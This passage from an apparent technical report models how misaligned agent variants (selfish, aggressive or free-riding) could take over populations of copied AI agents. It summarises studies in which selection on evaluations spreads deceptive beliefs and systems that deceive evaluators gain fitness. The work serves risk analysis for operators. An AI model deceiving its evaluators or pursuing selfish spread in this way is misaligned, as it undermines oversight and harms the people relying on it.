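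| w | Among U, linear | Among U, exponential | Among E, linear | Among E, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1.053 | 1.051 | 0.949 | 0.953 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Among unconditional sharers, the selfish agent always earns twice as much as the residents. Under the linear formula, this doubles its chance of being copied at w = 1 but raises it by only half a percent at w = 0.01, and its chance of takeover falls from 50% to 5% to 1.3% as w decreases down the table. Among enforcers at w = 1, a payoff near zero almost rules out copying under the linear formula but lowers the odds by only 38% under the exponential one. At w = 0.01, the enforcers' refusals hardly hurt the selfish agent, because most copying doesn't depend on trade.

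Researchers who simulate agents generally choose a selection intensity to suit the experiment. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with 24 players, in which a strategy's numbers in the next phase depended on the ratio of its score to the average. They squared this ratio "to amplify selection pressure", so a strategy scoring 10% above average grew by 21% before rounding. Squaring is reasonable if the aim is to see results within five phases, but it is not an estimate of how strongly a real operator responds to performance.

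Estimating w for a real deployment requires records of which agents the operator copied and what each agent was earning at the time. Suppose half the agents earn 1 and half earn 0.5, and 525 of 1,000 copies come from the higher-earning half. That half was copied 525/475, or about 1.105, times as often as the other, which gives w ≈ 0.19 under the linear formula. But chance alone can move this count by about 30 in either direction, so w could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to about 0.4. With ten times as many copies and the same proportions, the range narrows to roughly 0.12 to 0.26. An operator who copies a few agents a week would need years of records.

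The estimate also depends on the units. Points in the prisoner's dilemma run from 0 to 5 and payoffs in the sharing game from 0 to 1, so the same w describes much stronger selection in the first. The estimate assumes that the new variant will gain copies in the same way as the existing agents. A variant that earns little but impresses the person choosing which agents to copy would spread faster than expected from its payoff.

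### Copying the agents that score best on tests

An operator may copy the agents that do best on an evaluation, regardless of what agents earn from one another. The payoff is then the score, and the danger is that a harmful agent scores well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this case. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value to the world and a signal, which is how good it looks on the test. A belief is deceptive if its value is negative and its signal is positive. A model's fitness comes from the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions bring out. Its chance of being copied is an exponential function of that fitness, so true value has no direct effect on copying.

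In one set of runs, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs averaged 0.7 in both value and signal. Neutral ones averaged 0.1 in value and 0.2 in signal. Deceptive ones averaged −0.7 in value and 0.7 in signal, so on average they looked as good as the benign ones. When 10% of the beliefs were deceptive at the start, about 32% were deceptive at the end.

The 10% and 32% figures measure different things, so they don't establish a threefold increase. The 10% is the weight of one cluster, whereas the 32% includes every belief with negative value and positive signal, many of them from the neutral cluster, whose average value is barely above zero. By the second measure, about 26% of beliefs would already be deceptive at the start if each cluster had a standard deviation of 1, as in Eicher's single-cluster example, value and signal varied independently, and the other two clusters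 were equally common. The increase could therefore be fairly small.

Selection on the test removes neutral beliefs because they score badly, but it doesn't favor the benign cluster over the deceptive one. In the Moran process, a deceptive variant would have r above 1 against mediocre residents and r = 1 against benign ones. Stronger selection doesn't help with this. Without mutation, raising the selection strength mainly made Eicher's populations settle faster and had little effect on how deceptive they ended up.

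Eicher also tried improving the tests. When evaluators gradually got better at telling value from signal, deception fell, but so did average scores. Rewriting the tests to target common deceptive beliefs, when done alone, lowered the models' true value. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by about nine percentage points and left scores roughly unchanged. These results assume that beliefs act independently and their effects add up, that all evaluators are alike, and that no model is withdrawn, even for a very harmful belief. The last assumption makes deception easier than it might be in practice.

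Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors. Humans decide how much computing power each system gets, and that amount is its fitness. Harris proves that if fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deceiving the evaluators, average capability and average deception both rise towards the highest levels the systems can reach. This is because total fitness approaches its maximum, and the sum can only be at its maximum if both contributions are.

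The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy that reproduces itself unchanged forever. Without such conditions, fitness in the model can decline. The more questionable assumption is that capability and deception evolve independently, so that a system can have the most of both. If deceiving evaluators took so much effort away from the task that it lowered fitness overall, the fittest systems would be honest. The model also leaves out interaction between AI systems and the random loss of rare types. It gives the direction of selection over a very long time, not the chance that a single deceptive agent takes over.

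Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on well-defined computational tasks, rather than human judgment. Systems could still exploit flaws in the measure, but they would gain nothing from misleading people. This approach suits an operator whose agents do work that a program can check, but it is harder to apply where the quality of the work is a matter of judgment.

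If a fixed test alone decides copying, the payoff table reduces to one number per type, and the formula for a constant advantage applies. If the test adapts to the population, fitness depends on frequency again. Eicher's adaptive tests target deceptive beliefs that are common among successful models, so a deceptive variant would face the least scrutiny while it is a single copy and more as it spreads.

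## Computing the takeover probability with two types

Given a payoff table and a rule for turning payoffs into fitness, we can calculate a variant's fitness relative to a resident's for every number of variants from 1 to N − 1. With only two types, these values are enough to calculate the exact fixation probability in a spreadsheet.

### Deriving the formula

Let f_i be a variant's fitness when there are i variants in the population, and g_i a resident's. The copying and removal draws then give these chances of gaining and losing one variant:

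$$\text{gain}_i = \frac{i f_i}{i f_i + (N-i) g_i}\cdot\frac{N-i}{N}, \qquad \text{loss}_i = \frac{(N-i) g_i}{i f_i + (N-i) g_i}\cdot\frac{i}{N}$$

As with a constant advantage, dividing the loss by the gain leaves only the fitness ratio, here g_i/f_i.

Now let ρ_i be the takeover chance from i copies, so that ρ_0 = 0 and ρ_N = 1. As before, each ρ_i is a weighted average of the chances one count up and one count down, which Souza and colleagues rearrange to show how much each further copy is worth:

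$$\rho_{i+1} - \rho_i = \frac{g_i}{f_i}\,(\rho_i - \rho_{i-1})$$

The first copy is worth ρ_1. The second is worth g_1/f_1 times as much, the third g_2/f_2 times as much as the second, and so on. Together the N copies raise the takeover chance from 0 to 1, so their values add up to 1. Solving for ρ_1 gives the fixation probability of a single variant:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{1}{1 + Q_1 + Q_2 + \cdots + Q_{N-1}}, \qquad Q_j = \frac{g_1}{f_1}\cdot\frac{g_2}{f_2}\cdots\frac{g_j}{f_j}$$

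If all the ratios are 1, the takeover probability is 1/N. If they are all 1/r, the formula reduces to the one for a constant advantage. For a variant that starts with i copies, the numerator becomes the sum of the first i terms of the denominator.

### An aggressive agent among cooperative ones

The payoffs measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (with the Refine prompt) and GPT-5.4 Mini (with the Default prompt) give two worked examples. Take 12 agents, one aggressive and 11 cooperative, with fitness equal to total payoff as in the experiments of Willis and colleagues. The lone aggressive Claude agent scores 2.820 against each of its 11 partners, or 31.02 in total. Each cooperative agent scores 2.772 against the aggressive one and 2.997 against ten others, or 32.74. The first ratio is therefore 32.74/31.02 = 1.056. Repeating this at every count gives the other ratios, some of which are in the table:

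| Aggressive agents | Claude, ratio | Claude, product so far | GPT, ratio | GPT, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.056 | 1.06 | 2.618 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.068 | 1.20 | 2.318 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 1.087 | 1.51 | 1.855 | 121 |
| 9 | 1.108 | 2.02 | 1.377 | 435 |
| 11 | 1.124 | 2.53 | 1.050 | 555 |

The leading 1 and the 11 products for Claude add up to 18.8, so the fixation probability is 1/18.8, or 5.3%. For GPT, the sum is about 2,285, so the probability is 0.044%. The neutral benchmark for 12 agents is 1/12, or 8.3%. Compared with this benchmark, selection makes an aggressive takeover about 190 times less likely among the GPT agents, but only about a third less likely among the Claude agents.

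As aggressive agents become more common, their disadvantage grows in the Claude population and shrinks in the GPT population. This makes the GPT population much harder to take over, because the first ratio, which applies when there is only one aggressive agent, is a factor in all 11 products, while the last ratio is a factor in only one.

The last product also gives the chance of the reverse takeover. A single cooperative agent among 11 aggressive ones is 2.53 times as likely to take over as a single aggressive agent among 11 cooperative ones for Claude, and 555 times as likely for GPT. That makes 13% and 24%. (The ratio of the two probabilities becomes important once new variants keep appearing.)

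### A selfish agent among enforcers

In the sharing game, we can find the sum with pen and paper. Suppose again that fitness equals payoff. With i selfish agents and N − i enforcers, a selfish agent earns i/N and an enforcer earns (1 − s)(N − i)/N, so

$$\frac{g_i}{f_i} = \frac{(1-s)(N-i)}{i}$$

With ten agents and s = 0.5, the ratios at one, two, three and four selfish agents are 4.5, 2, 1.17 and 0.75. Selection therefore opposes the selfish type until it has four copies and favours it from then on.

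The product of the first j ratios is (1 − s)^j times the number of ways to choose j items out of N − 1. By the binomial theorem, these terms add up to (2 − s)^(N−1). This gives the closed form that Chassang proves for a selfish agent among enforcers, along with the reverse probability for an enforcer among selfish agents:

$$\rho_{S \text{ among } E} = (2-s)^{-(N-1)}, \qquad \rho_{E \text{ among } S} = \left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}$$

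At s = 0.5, the selfish agent's chance of taking over is 2.6% in a population of ten and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ in a population of 100. Once selfish agents have taken over, a single enforcer is even less likely to reverse the takeover. Its chance among ten agents is 0.005%, 512 times smaller than the selfish agent's. Enforcers lose most of their trade when rare, just as selfish agents do, but they also give away half of what they make.

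As in the earlier averages, each agent counts among its own possible partners here, but the formulas also have a more natural interpretation. Leave the agent out of its own partners, and suppose that enforcers mistake a selfish agent for a sharer in one meeting out of N. The ratio g_i/f_i then comes out exactly the same. So the figure for 100 agents assumes that enforcers are wrong 1% of the time, and the figure for ten agents that they are wrong 10% of the time. If we keep the population at 100 and s at 0.5, the error rate has a very large effect:

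| Enforcers' error rate | Selfish agent's chance of taking over |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 30% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 9% |

Enforcers who miss three selfish agents in ten still make a takeover about 18 times less likely than the neutral benchmark of 1%. Enforcers who miss half are at the error limit of 1 − s and provide no protection.

The chance also depends heavily on how many agents acquire the selfish aim at the same time, for example through an edit to a file that several of them read. For ten agents and s = 0.5, the formula gives:

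| Selfish agents at the start | Chance of taking over | Neutral benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 | 38% | 30% |
| 4 | 65% | 40% |
| 5 | 86% | 50% |

With 100 agents, the chance of takeover rises more sharply with the starting share of selfish agents. Twenty-five selfish agents have about a 3% chance of taking over, 33 have a 46% chance and 40 have a 92% chance.

### Four ways for two types to compare

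Let a be what a variant earns from another variant and b what it earns from a resident. Let c be what a resident earns from a variant and d what it earns from another resident. In a large population, a rare variant meets almost only residents, so it is ahead if b is greater than d. When variants are common, they are ahead if a is greater than c. That makes four cases, leaving aside ties. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, worked out what happens to a single variant in each of them as the population grows:

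| Case | Payoffs | Example | Chance that one variant takes over a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant dominates | a > c, b > d | Selfish agent among unconditional sharers | Approaches 1 − d/b |
| Resident dominates | a < c, b < d | Aggressive agent among cooperative Claude agents | Shrinks exponentially with N |
| Each resists the other | a > c, b < d | Selfish agent among enforcers | Shrinks exponentially with N |
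| Both coexist | a < c, b > d | Free-riding agent (described below) | Approaches 1 − d/b or shrinks exponentially |

The limit 1 − d/b depends only on the payoffs that matter while the variant is rare. A selfish agent among unconditional sharers has b = 1 and d = 0.5 when s = 0.5, so its chance of taking over is 50%. That chance would stay the same if selfish agents earned a little less from one another, as long as the variant still dominated.

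Antal and Scheuring also studied how long a successful takeover takes. In the first three cases it is fast, with the average number of steps growing roughly in proportion to N ln N. Their approximation gives about 1,400 steps for a selfish agent to take over 100 unconditional sharers, compared with 9,900 for a neutral variant. Successful takeovers are also fast when each type resists the other. A selfish agent would hardly ever get past a large group of enforcers, but if it did, the operator would have little time to react.

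Most of the measured payoffs for language models fall into the second case. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, repeated the prisoner's dilemma experiment with four Chinese models, this time using a single model to turn every strategy into code. That paper and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* together cover 24 combinations of model and prompt. In all 24, an aggressive agent earns less from a cooperative partner than two cooperative agents earn from each other, so a lone aggressive agent in a large cooperative population would start at a disadvantage. In 17 of them, cooperative agents still earn more when aggressive agents are common. In the other seven, aggressive agents earn more when they are common, although in one of these the difference is only 0.001 points.

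GLM-5.1 with the Prose prompt, which presents the dilemma as a real-world scenario, is one of the clearer of the seven examples. Its aggressive agents earn more than its cooperative ones once they make up about 70% of the population. A lone aggressive agent among 11 cooperative ones has a 3.7% chance of taking over, and a lone cooperative agent among 11 aggressive ones has a 5.8% chance, both below the 8.3% benchmark. A lone aggressive Claude agent has a higher chance, 5.3%, even though aggressive Claude agents never earn more than cooperative ones. Knowing which of the four cases applies is therefore not enough to rank populations by risk, at least when they are this small.

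In small populations, even comparing a with c and b with d can mislead. Taylor and colleagues give the example a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1, where the variant earns more than a resident from either kind of partner. But an agent can't interact with itself, so a lone variant meets only residents and earns 1.02 from each, while every resident earns 3 from its meeting with the variant. In populations of up to 50, a single variant takes over less often than a neutral one would. Among 12 agents, its chance is 4.9%. The population must have at least 102 agents before selection favours the variant by every measure that Taylor and colleagues use.

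A larger population can make takeover more likely. With a constant advantage or handicap, a single variant's chance always falls as N grows. But Pires and Broom (2022), in *More can be better*, checked all 24 rankings of four different payoffs and found that in 12 of them the chance can rise with N over some range. For a variant with a = 10, b = 3, c = 2 and d = 1, the chance is 60% in a population of two and rises towards 67% as the population grows.

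### When both types persist

The fixation probability can be most misleading when the two types can coexist. Suppose a free-riding variant takes credit for its partner's work, earning 1.5 from a resident and nothing from another free-rider, while residents earn 1 from everyone. Free-riders do better than residents until they make up a third of the population, and worse beyond that. If fitness equals payoff, a single free-rider among 100 agents has a fixation probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁵, even though selection favors free-riders while they are rare.

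Although the free-rider is unlikely to take over, it has a 31% chance of multiplying until it makes up a third of the agents, and the population then stays near that mixture for a very long time. Even counting the runs in which the variant disappears early, it takes more than 100,000 steps on average until only one type is left, compared with 518 for a neutral variant. At one replacement a day, that is almost 300 years. The misaligned minority would eventually die out, but that makes little difference to the operator, because the system is unlikely to exist that long.

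Zhou and Qian (2011), in *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe such a mixture as the bottom of a well. The population slides in quickly and can leave only through a long run of unlikely draws. The required run gets longer as the population grows, so the waiting time increases exponentially with N. For the free-rider, doubling the population from 100 to 200 raises the average wait from about 100,000 steps to about 200 million. With ten agents, it takes only about 46 steps for one type to disappear, compared with 28 for a neutral variant. Antal and Scheuring found that, for some payoffs, types that coexist in theory reach fixation faster than neutral types in small populations.

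The composition of the mixture determines which type is likely to win. *Emergent frequency-dependent selection predicts mutation outcomes in complex ecological communities* (2025) finds that if the mixture is closer to the mutant's extinction than to its fixation, random fluctuations are exponentially more likely to eliminate the mutant than to complete its takeover. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, build this into their definition by calling a mixture "metastable" only if each type still has a real chance of winning. When agents interact in pairs, only an even split qualifies. The free-rider's mixture would therefore not count as metastable, although it could last for centuries. The mixture's duration matters more to an operator than which type wins afterwards.

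The two types also coexist for long only if payoffs strongly affect which agents are copied. In *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, Altrock and Traulsen (2008) derive approximate waiting times for a small selection intensity w. With w = 0.01 and 100 agents, their formula gives about 540 steps until one type is gone in the free-rider example, compared with 518 in the neutral case. The operator would still have free-riders for a while, but hardly longer than a neutral variant.

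### The one-third law

When selection is weak, the exact formula reduces to a simple rule. Let Δ_k be a variant's payoff minus a resident's when there are k variants. For small w, the ratio g_k/f_k is approximately 1 − wΔ_k. Multiplying numbers that are all close to 1 is almost the same as adding up their small deviations from 1, so

$$\rho_1 \approx \frac{1}{N - w\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}(N-k)\,\Delta_k}$$

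The weight is N − k because the ratio for k variants is a factor in N − k of the products. Low counts therefore matter more than high counts. The average of the counts from 1 to N − 1, using these weights, is (N + 1)/3. Because the payoff difference is linear in the number of variants, the weighted sum is positive exactly when the payoff difference is positive at that average count.

In a large population, weak selection favours a variant's takeover if variants earn more than residents when variants make up a third of the population. Nowak and colleagues introduced this one-third law in 2004. If each type resists invasion by the other, this means the invasion barrier must be below one third. In terms of payoffs, the condition is a + 2b > c + 2d, so what each type earns from residents counts twice as much as what it earns from variants.

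In the sharing game, selfish agents and enforcers earn the same when selfish agents make up a share (1 − s)/(2 − s) of the population. At s = 0.5 this barrier is exactly one third. If enforcers give more than half of their product to humans, the barrier is lower, and weak selection favours a selfish takeover in a large population. In smaller populations, the average count (N + 1)/3 is slightly more than a third of N, so enforcers can afford to give a little less. With strong selection, they can give much more. The table shows the value of s above which a single selfish agent takes over more often than a neutral variant would:

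| Number of agents | Weak selection | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The law gives only the direction of the effect, and the effect can be tiny. With ten agents, s = 0.5 and w = 0.01, selection favours the selfish agent but raises its chance of taking over only from 10% to 10.02%.

*Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof, 2006) shows that whether selection is weak enough for the one-third law to hold depends on the product Nw. The law holds when Nw is much smaller than 1. When Nw is very large and each type resists the other, selection opposes takeover in both directions, as the replicator equation would suggest. Between these extremes, there is no universal threshold like one third, and whether selection opposes takeover depends on all four payoffs.

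The transition affects how much an operator can rely on enforcers. With 100 agents and s = 0.5, a selfish agent's chance of taking over is about 1% at w = 0.01, 0.7% at w = 0.1 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at w = 1.

### Resisting an invasion and preventing a takeover

Taylor and colleagues apply two tests to a resident population. It passes the invasion test if a lone variant is less fit than the residents, and the replacement test if a lone variant takes over with probability less than 1/N. Nowak and colleagues count a type as evolutionarily stable in a finite population only if it passes both.

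A population can pass one test and fail the other, as the sharing game shows. With ten agents, w = 1, and enforcers who give away 80% of what they make, a lone selfish agent earns 0.10 and an enforcer 0.18, so the enforcers pass the invasion test comfortably. Yet the selfish agent has a 19% chance of taking over, almost twice the neutral benchmark, because it is at a disadvantage only while it is alone. It has a 36% chance of gaining a second copy before it disappears, and two selfish agents each earn more than an enforcer.

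The free-rider is a counterexample in the other direction. When it first appears, it is almost 50% fitter than the residents, so the residents fail the invasion test. They still pass the replacement test by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

If we apply both tests to each of the two types, there are 16 combinations of results. Taylor and colleagues prove that only eight can occur, and Souza and colleagues show that only five remain in large populations when w is fixed. Taylor and colleagues rule out one combination that would be especially inconvenient for an operator, in which the variant is less fit than the residents both when there is one variant and when only one resident is left, but still has a chance above 1/N of taking over.

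This suggests that an operator should test a real variant with two trials. The first is the invasion test, which runs one copy alongside the residents to see whether it earns less than they do. The second runs a population in which almost all the agents are copies of the variant, to see whether it also earns less when it is common. If it earns less in both trials, selection opposes a takeover. If it earns less when rare but more when common, the operator has to estimate the invasion barrier and calculate the fixation probability.

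## Computing the takeover probability with three or more types

The two-type formula assumes that all residents are alike, so it doesn't apply when a selfish agent in the sharing game appears in a population of both enforcers and unconditional sharers. With 100 agents, s = 0.5 and fitness equal to payoff, the formula gives a selfish agent a 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ chance of taking over when the other 99 are all enforcers and a 50% chance when they are all unconditional sharers.

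### Why the two-type formula fails

With two types, the number of misaligned agents changes by at most one per step. The takeover probability at each number therefore depends only on the probabilities at the two neighbouring numbers, so we can calculate them one after another.

With three types, the number of selfish agents doesn't determine how many of the others are enforcers. Ferreira and Neves represent the possible populations as points on a triangular grid. At each corner only one type is left, and along each side one type is missing. A step that changes the population copies an agent of one type and deletes an agent of another, which can happen in six ways, each leading to a different neighbouring point. The takeover chance at a point is a weighted average of the chances at these six neighbours. Because each equation involves six neighbours, we can no longer calculate the values one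 after another, as we could with two types, and have to solve for all of them together.

Wang, Fu and colleagues had already set up the same equations in *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations*. Ferreira and Neves added the missing proofs.

### Setting up the equations

Suppose there are i selfish agents, j enforcers and N − i − j unconditional sharers, and let α_{i,j} be the chance that the selfish type takes over. Let p^{XY} be the chance that the next step copies an agent of type X and deletes one of type Y. If n_X is the number of agents of type X and f_X is their fitness, the copying and removal draws give

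$$p^{XY} = \frac{n_X f_X}{n_S f_S + n_E f_E + n_U f_U}\cdot\frac{n_Y}{N}$$

Steps that leave the population unchanged don't affect who wins in the end. Leaving them out gives one equation for each point inside the triangle, where P is the sum of the six chances on the right:

$$P\,\alpha_{i,j} = p^{SE}\alpha_{i+1,j-1} + p^{ES}\alpha_{i-1,j+1} + p^{SU}\alpha_{i+1,j} + p^{US}\alpha_{i-1,j} + p^{EU}\alpha_{i,j+1} + p^{UE}\alpha_{i,j-1}$$

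We already know the selfish agents' chance of taking over on the sides of the triangle. It is zero on the side with no selfish agents, and the two-type formula gives the values on the other two sides. That leaves (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 unknowns and the same number of linear equations. To find the enforcers' chance of taking over, we keep the same coefficients and change only the values on the sides.

The equations have exactly one solution. If there were two, their difference would be zero on the sides, and at every inside point it would be a weighted average of its values at the six neighbouring points. A weighted average can equal the largest of the six values only if all six are equal. So if the difference were largest at an inside point, it would have the same value at all the neighbours of that point, at their neighbours, and so on out to a side, where it is zero. The largest difference is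 therefore zero. By the same argument, so is the smallest, which means the two solutions are identical. Since the system is linear and has as many equations as unknowns, having at most one solution guarantees that it has one.

Ferreira and Neves assume that all payoffs are positive, but some payoffs in the sharing game are zero. The proof still works because each type has positive fitness at every interior point.

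### Solving for three and four agents

With three agents there is only one inside point, which has one agent of each type. At s = 0.5, and with each agent again counted among its own possible partners, the enforcer's fitness is 1/3, the unconditional sharer's is 1/2 and the selfish agent's is 2/3. Their chances of being copied are therefore 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9. If the population changes, the deleted agent is equally likely to be either of the other two:

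| Copied | Deleted | New population | Weight | Selfish type's chance from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | U | 2 E, 1 S | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| E | S | 2 E, 1 U | 1/9 | 0 |
| U | E | 2 U, 1 S | 1/6 | 4/7 |
| U | S | 1 E, 2 U | 1/6 | 0 |
| S | E | 1 U, 2 S | 2/9 | 6/7 |
| S | U | 1 E, 2 S | 2/9 | 8/9 |

Multiplying each weight by the chance next to it and adding the results gives the selfish agent a 302/567 chance of taking over, or about 53.3%. The same calculation gives the unconditional sharer 25.1% and the enforcer 21.6%. The selfish agent's chance is 4/9, or 44%, against two enforcers and 4/7, or 57%, against two unconditional sharers.

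With four agents there are three inside points, and their values depend on one another. Let a be the selfish type's chance when there are two enforcers and one agent of each other type, b its chance when there are two unconditional sharers, and c its chance when there are two selfish agents. The equations are

$$4.5a = b + c + 0.593$$

$$5.375b = 0.75a + 1.5c + 1.133$$

$$5.25c = 0.5a + b + 3.430$$

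The solution is a = 0.415, b = 0.488 and c = 0.786. A single selfish agent's chance of taking over now depends on the other three agents as follows:

| Other three agents | Selfish agent's chance |
|---|---|
| 3 E | 29.6% |
| 2 E, 1 U | 41.5% |
| 1 E, 2 U | 48.8% |
| 3 U | 53.3% |

Replacing the first enforcer with an unconditional sharer raises the selfish agent's chance of taking over by 12 percentage points, and replacing the last one raises it by less than 5. In these tiny populations, the selfish agent is more likely to take over than a neutral variant would be, even when all the other agents are enforcers.

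### How unconditional sharers let selfish agents in

In a large population, a single selfish agent can trade only with the unconditional sharers. If they make up a fraction u of the population, the selfish agent earns u. Both resident types earn almost exactly 1 − s, because they hardly ever meet a selfish agent. A rare selfish type therefore tends to spread when u is greater than 1 − s. This requires more than half of the population to be unconditional sharers if sharers give half their product to humans, but only just over 20% if they give 80%.

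Above this threshold, the selfish agent starts with a relative fitness of r = u/(1 − s), and its chance of taking over a large population is about 1 − 1/r. With s = 0.5 and three quarters of the population sharing unconditionally, this chance is about 33%. As the selfish type spreads, the enforcers lose trade and become a smaller share of the population, so the selfish type's advantage grows. Below the threshold, its chance of taking over approaches zero as the population size increases.

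Enforcers do worst when selfish agents are common. In the three-agent example, two selfish agents eliminate the last enforcer with probability 8/9, compared with 6/7 for the last unconditional sharer. In the sharing game, enforcers resist selfish agents better than unconditional sharers do while selfish agents are a minority, but worse once selfish agents are a majority.

An operator can't count on the residents staying mostly enforcers. Without selfish agents, enforcers and unconditional sharers have equal payoffs, so their shares can drift over many mutations. Something similar happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes results by García and van Veelen in which more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500 were indirect invasions, where a neutral mutant makes it possible for another type to invade.

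Wang and colleagues distinguish variants that selection favours whatever the mix of residents from variants that it favours only for some mixes. With s = 0.5, selection favours a selfish agent for every mix in a population of three or four, but only for some mixes in a population of ten. In the population of ten, the selfish agent's chance of taking over is 2.6% among enforcers and 50% among unconditional sharers, compared with 10% for a neutral variant.

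The one-third law has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues studied a single tit-for-tat player among players who always cooperate and players who always defect, with 50 players and w = 0.1. For some mixes of cooperators and defectors, the one-third law, which compares tit-for-tat only with constant defectors, correctly predicted when selection would favour tit-for-tat. With ten rounds per match, selection favoured it in every mix only if cooperators gave up less than about 71% of the benefit they provided, instead of less than 75%. These thresholds come from curves fitted to numerical results, not from a proof.

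In other examples, Wang and colleagues found that the single variant's chance of taking over didn't always rise or fall steadily as one kind of resident replaced the other. An operator who tests a variant only against each kind of resident separately could therefore miss the mix in which it is most dangerous.

### When to solve and when to simulate

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of types. With 100 agents, counting only populations in which every type is present, it is:

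| Number of types | Unknowns |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4,851 |
| 4 | 156,849 |
| 5 | 3,764,376 |
| 6 | 71,523,144 |

For four types, the known values on the boundary must themselves come from three-type systems, which have to be solved too.

These systems are easier to handle than their size suggests, because most coefficients are zero. With four types, a full table of coefficients would take almost 200 gigabytes. But each population has only twelve neighbours, so a program needs to store only the nonzero coefficients, about two million numbers.

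Hindersin, Möller and colleagues (2015) used this approach in *Exact numerical calculation of fixation probability and time on graphs* for populations in which each agent can replace only certain others. A population of 23 then has more than eight million states, one for each way of placing the variants. Their program solved such systems in a few minutes on a laptop. In populations of up to 20, its relative error was below 1 in 100,000 when every agent could replace every other. An ordinary computer should therefore easily handle three or four types with 100 agents, and five types may be feasible too.

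The program solves the equations by repeated approximation and stops when the remaining error is small enough. An error that hardly affects a probability of 50% can be far larger than a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so very small probabilities may need exact fractions or extra digits. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, warn that strong selection can also produce numbers too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. In one of their examples, with only 20 individuals, a ratio is about 10⁸⁴.

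The alternative is to simulate the process many times and count the takeovers. If the true probability is p and we run R simulations, the standard error as a fraction of p is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pR}}$$

To get this down to 10%, we need about 100(1 − p)/p runs:

| Case | Takeover chance | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| One S with one E and one U | 53% | 90 |
| Neutral variant among 100 agents | 1% | 9,900 |
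| Aggressive agent among 11 cooperative GPT-5.4 Mini agents | 0.044% | 230,000 |
| Variant with a 10% handicap among 100 agents | 0.0003% | 33 million |
| Selfish agent among 99 enforcers | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |

If none of 500 simulation runs ends in a takeover, the 95% upper limit on the takeover probability is about 0.6%. The true probability could still be more than half the neutral benchmark, which is 1% for 100 agents.

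*When the mean is not enough* (2015) notes that the number of simulation runs is the bottleneck when fixation is rare, whereas the length of each run grows exponentially with population size when types can coexist. Solving the equations avoids both problems and covers every starting mix at once, while simulations have to be repeated for each mix.

With a fixed payoff table and three or four types, solving the equations is usually better than simulating. Simulation makes more sense when there are many types, or when agents change their behaviour in ways a payoff table can't describe, as long as the takeover probability isn't tiny.

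### Bounds from two-type processes

When the system is too large to solve, upper and lower bounds on the takeover probability may be enough. Ferreira and Neves obtain such bounds by comparing the three-type process with a simpler process that tracks only the number of variants.

For each number of selfish agents, one mix of residents gives them both the lowest chance of gaining a copy and the highest chance of losing one. The comparison process uses these worst-case chances at every count. A method called coupling runs the comparison process and the real one with the same random numbers. While their counts are equal, every gain in the comparison process comes with a gain in the real one, and every loss in the real process comes with a loss in the comparison. A further condition prevents the comparison from overtaking when it is one copy behind. The real count therefore never falls below the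 comparison count, so whenever the comparison ends in a takeover, the real process does too.

The formula for two types then gives a lower bound on the takeover probability. Using the best mix for the selfish agents at each count gives an upper bound. Ferreira and Neves prove that these bounds hold in large enough populations, but they aren't sure whether the restriction on size is necessary.

With constant fitness, the bounds hold for any population size. Suppose a variant has fitness 1.1 in a population of 100, while some residents have fitness 1 and others 0.95. Whatever the mix of residents, the variant's chance of taking over is at least 9.1%, which it would be if all residents had fitness 1, and at most 13.6%, which it would be if they all had fitness 0.95.

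In the sharing game, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. For one selfish agent among four, they are 27.6% and 55.8%, while the exact chances for the two mixed groups are 41.5% and 48.8%. With 100 agents and s = 0.5, the bounds are about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 50%, so they show little more than that the chance is at most about 50%. The method assumes that the residents always have the worst or best possible mix, although the real mix can't change that quickly.

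The bounds are more informative when the variant is already common. Ferreira and Neves consider a type that is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that it earns more against its own type than any other type earns against it. They prove that such a type has a threshold share, below 100%, and that if it starts above this threshold, its takeover probability approaches 1 as the population grows, whatever the mix of the other types.

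In the sharing game's payoff table, only the selfish type is a strict Nash equilibrium. The enforcer type is not, because an unconditional sharer earns as much from an enforcer as another enforcer does. With s = 0.5, selfish agents are at least twice as likely to gain a copy as to lose one whenever they make up half the population or more. If 60 of 100 agents are selfish, their chance of taking over is therefore at least 99.9%, whatever types the other 40 are. The theorem provides no such lower bound for enforcers, even when they make up almost the entire population.

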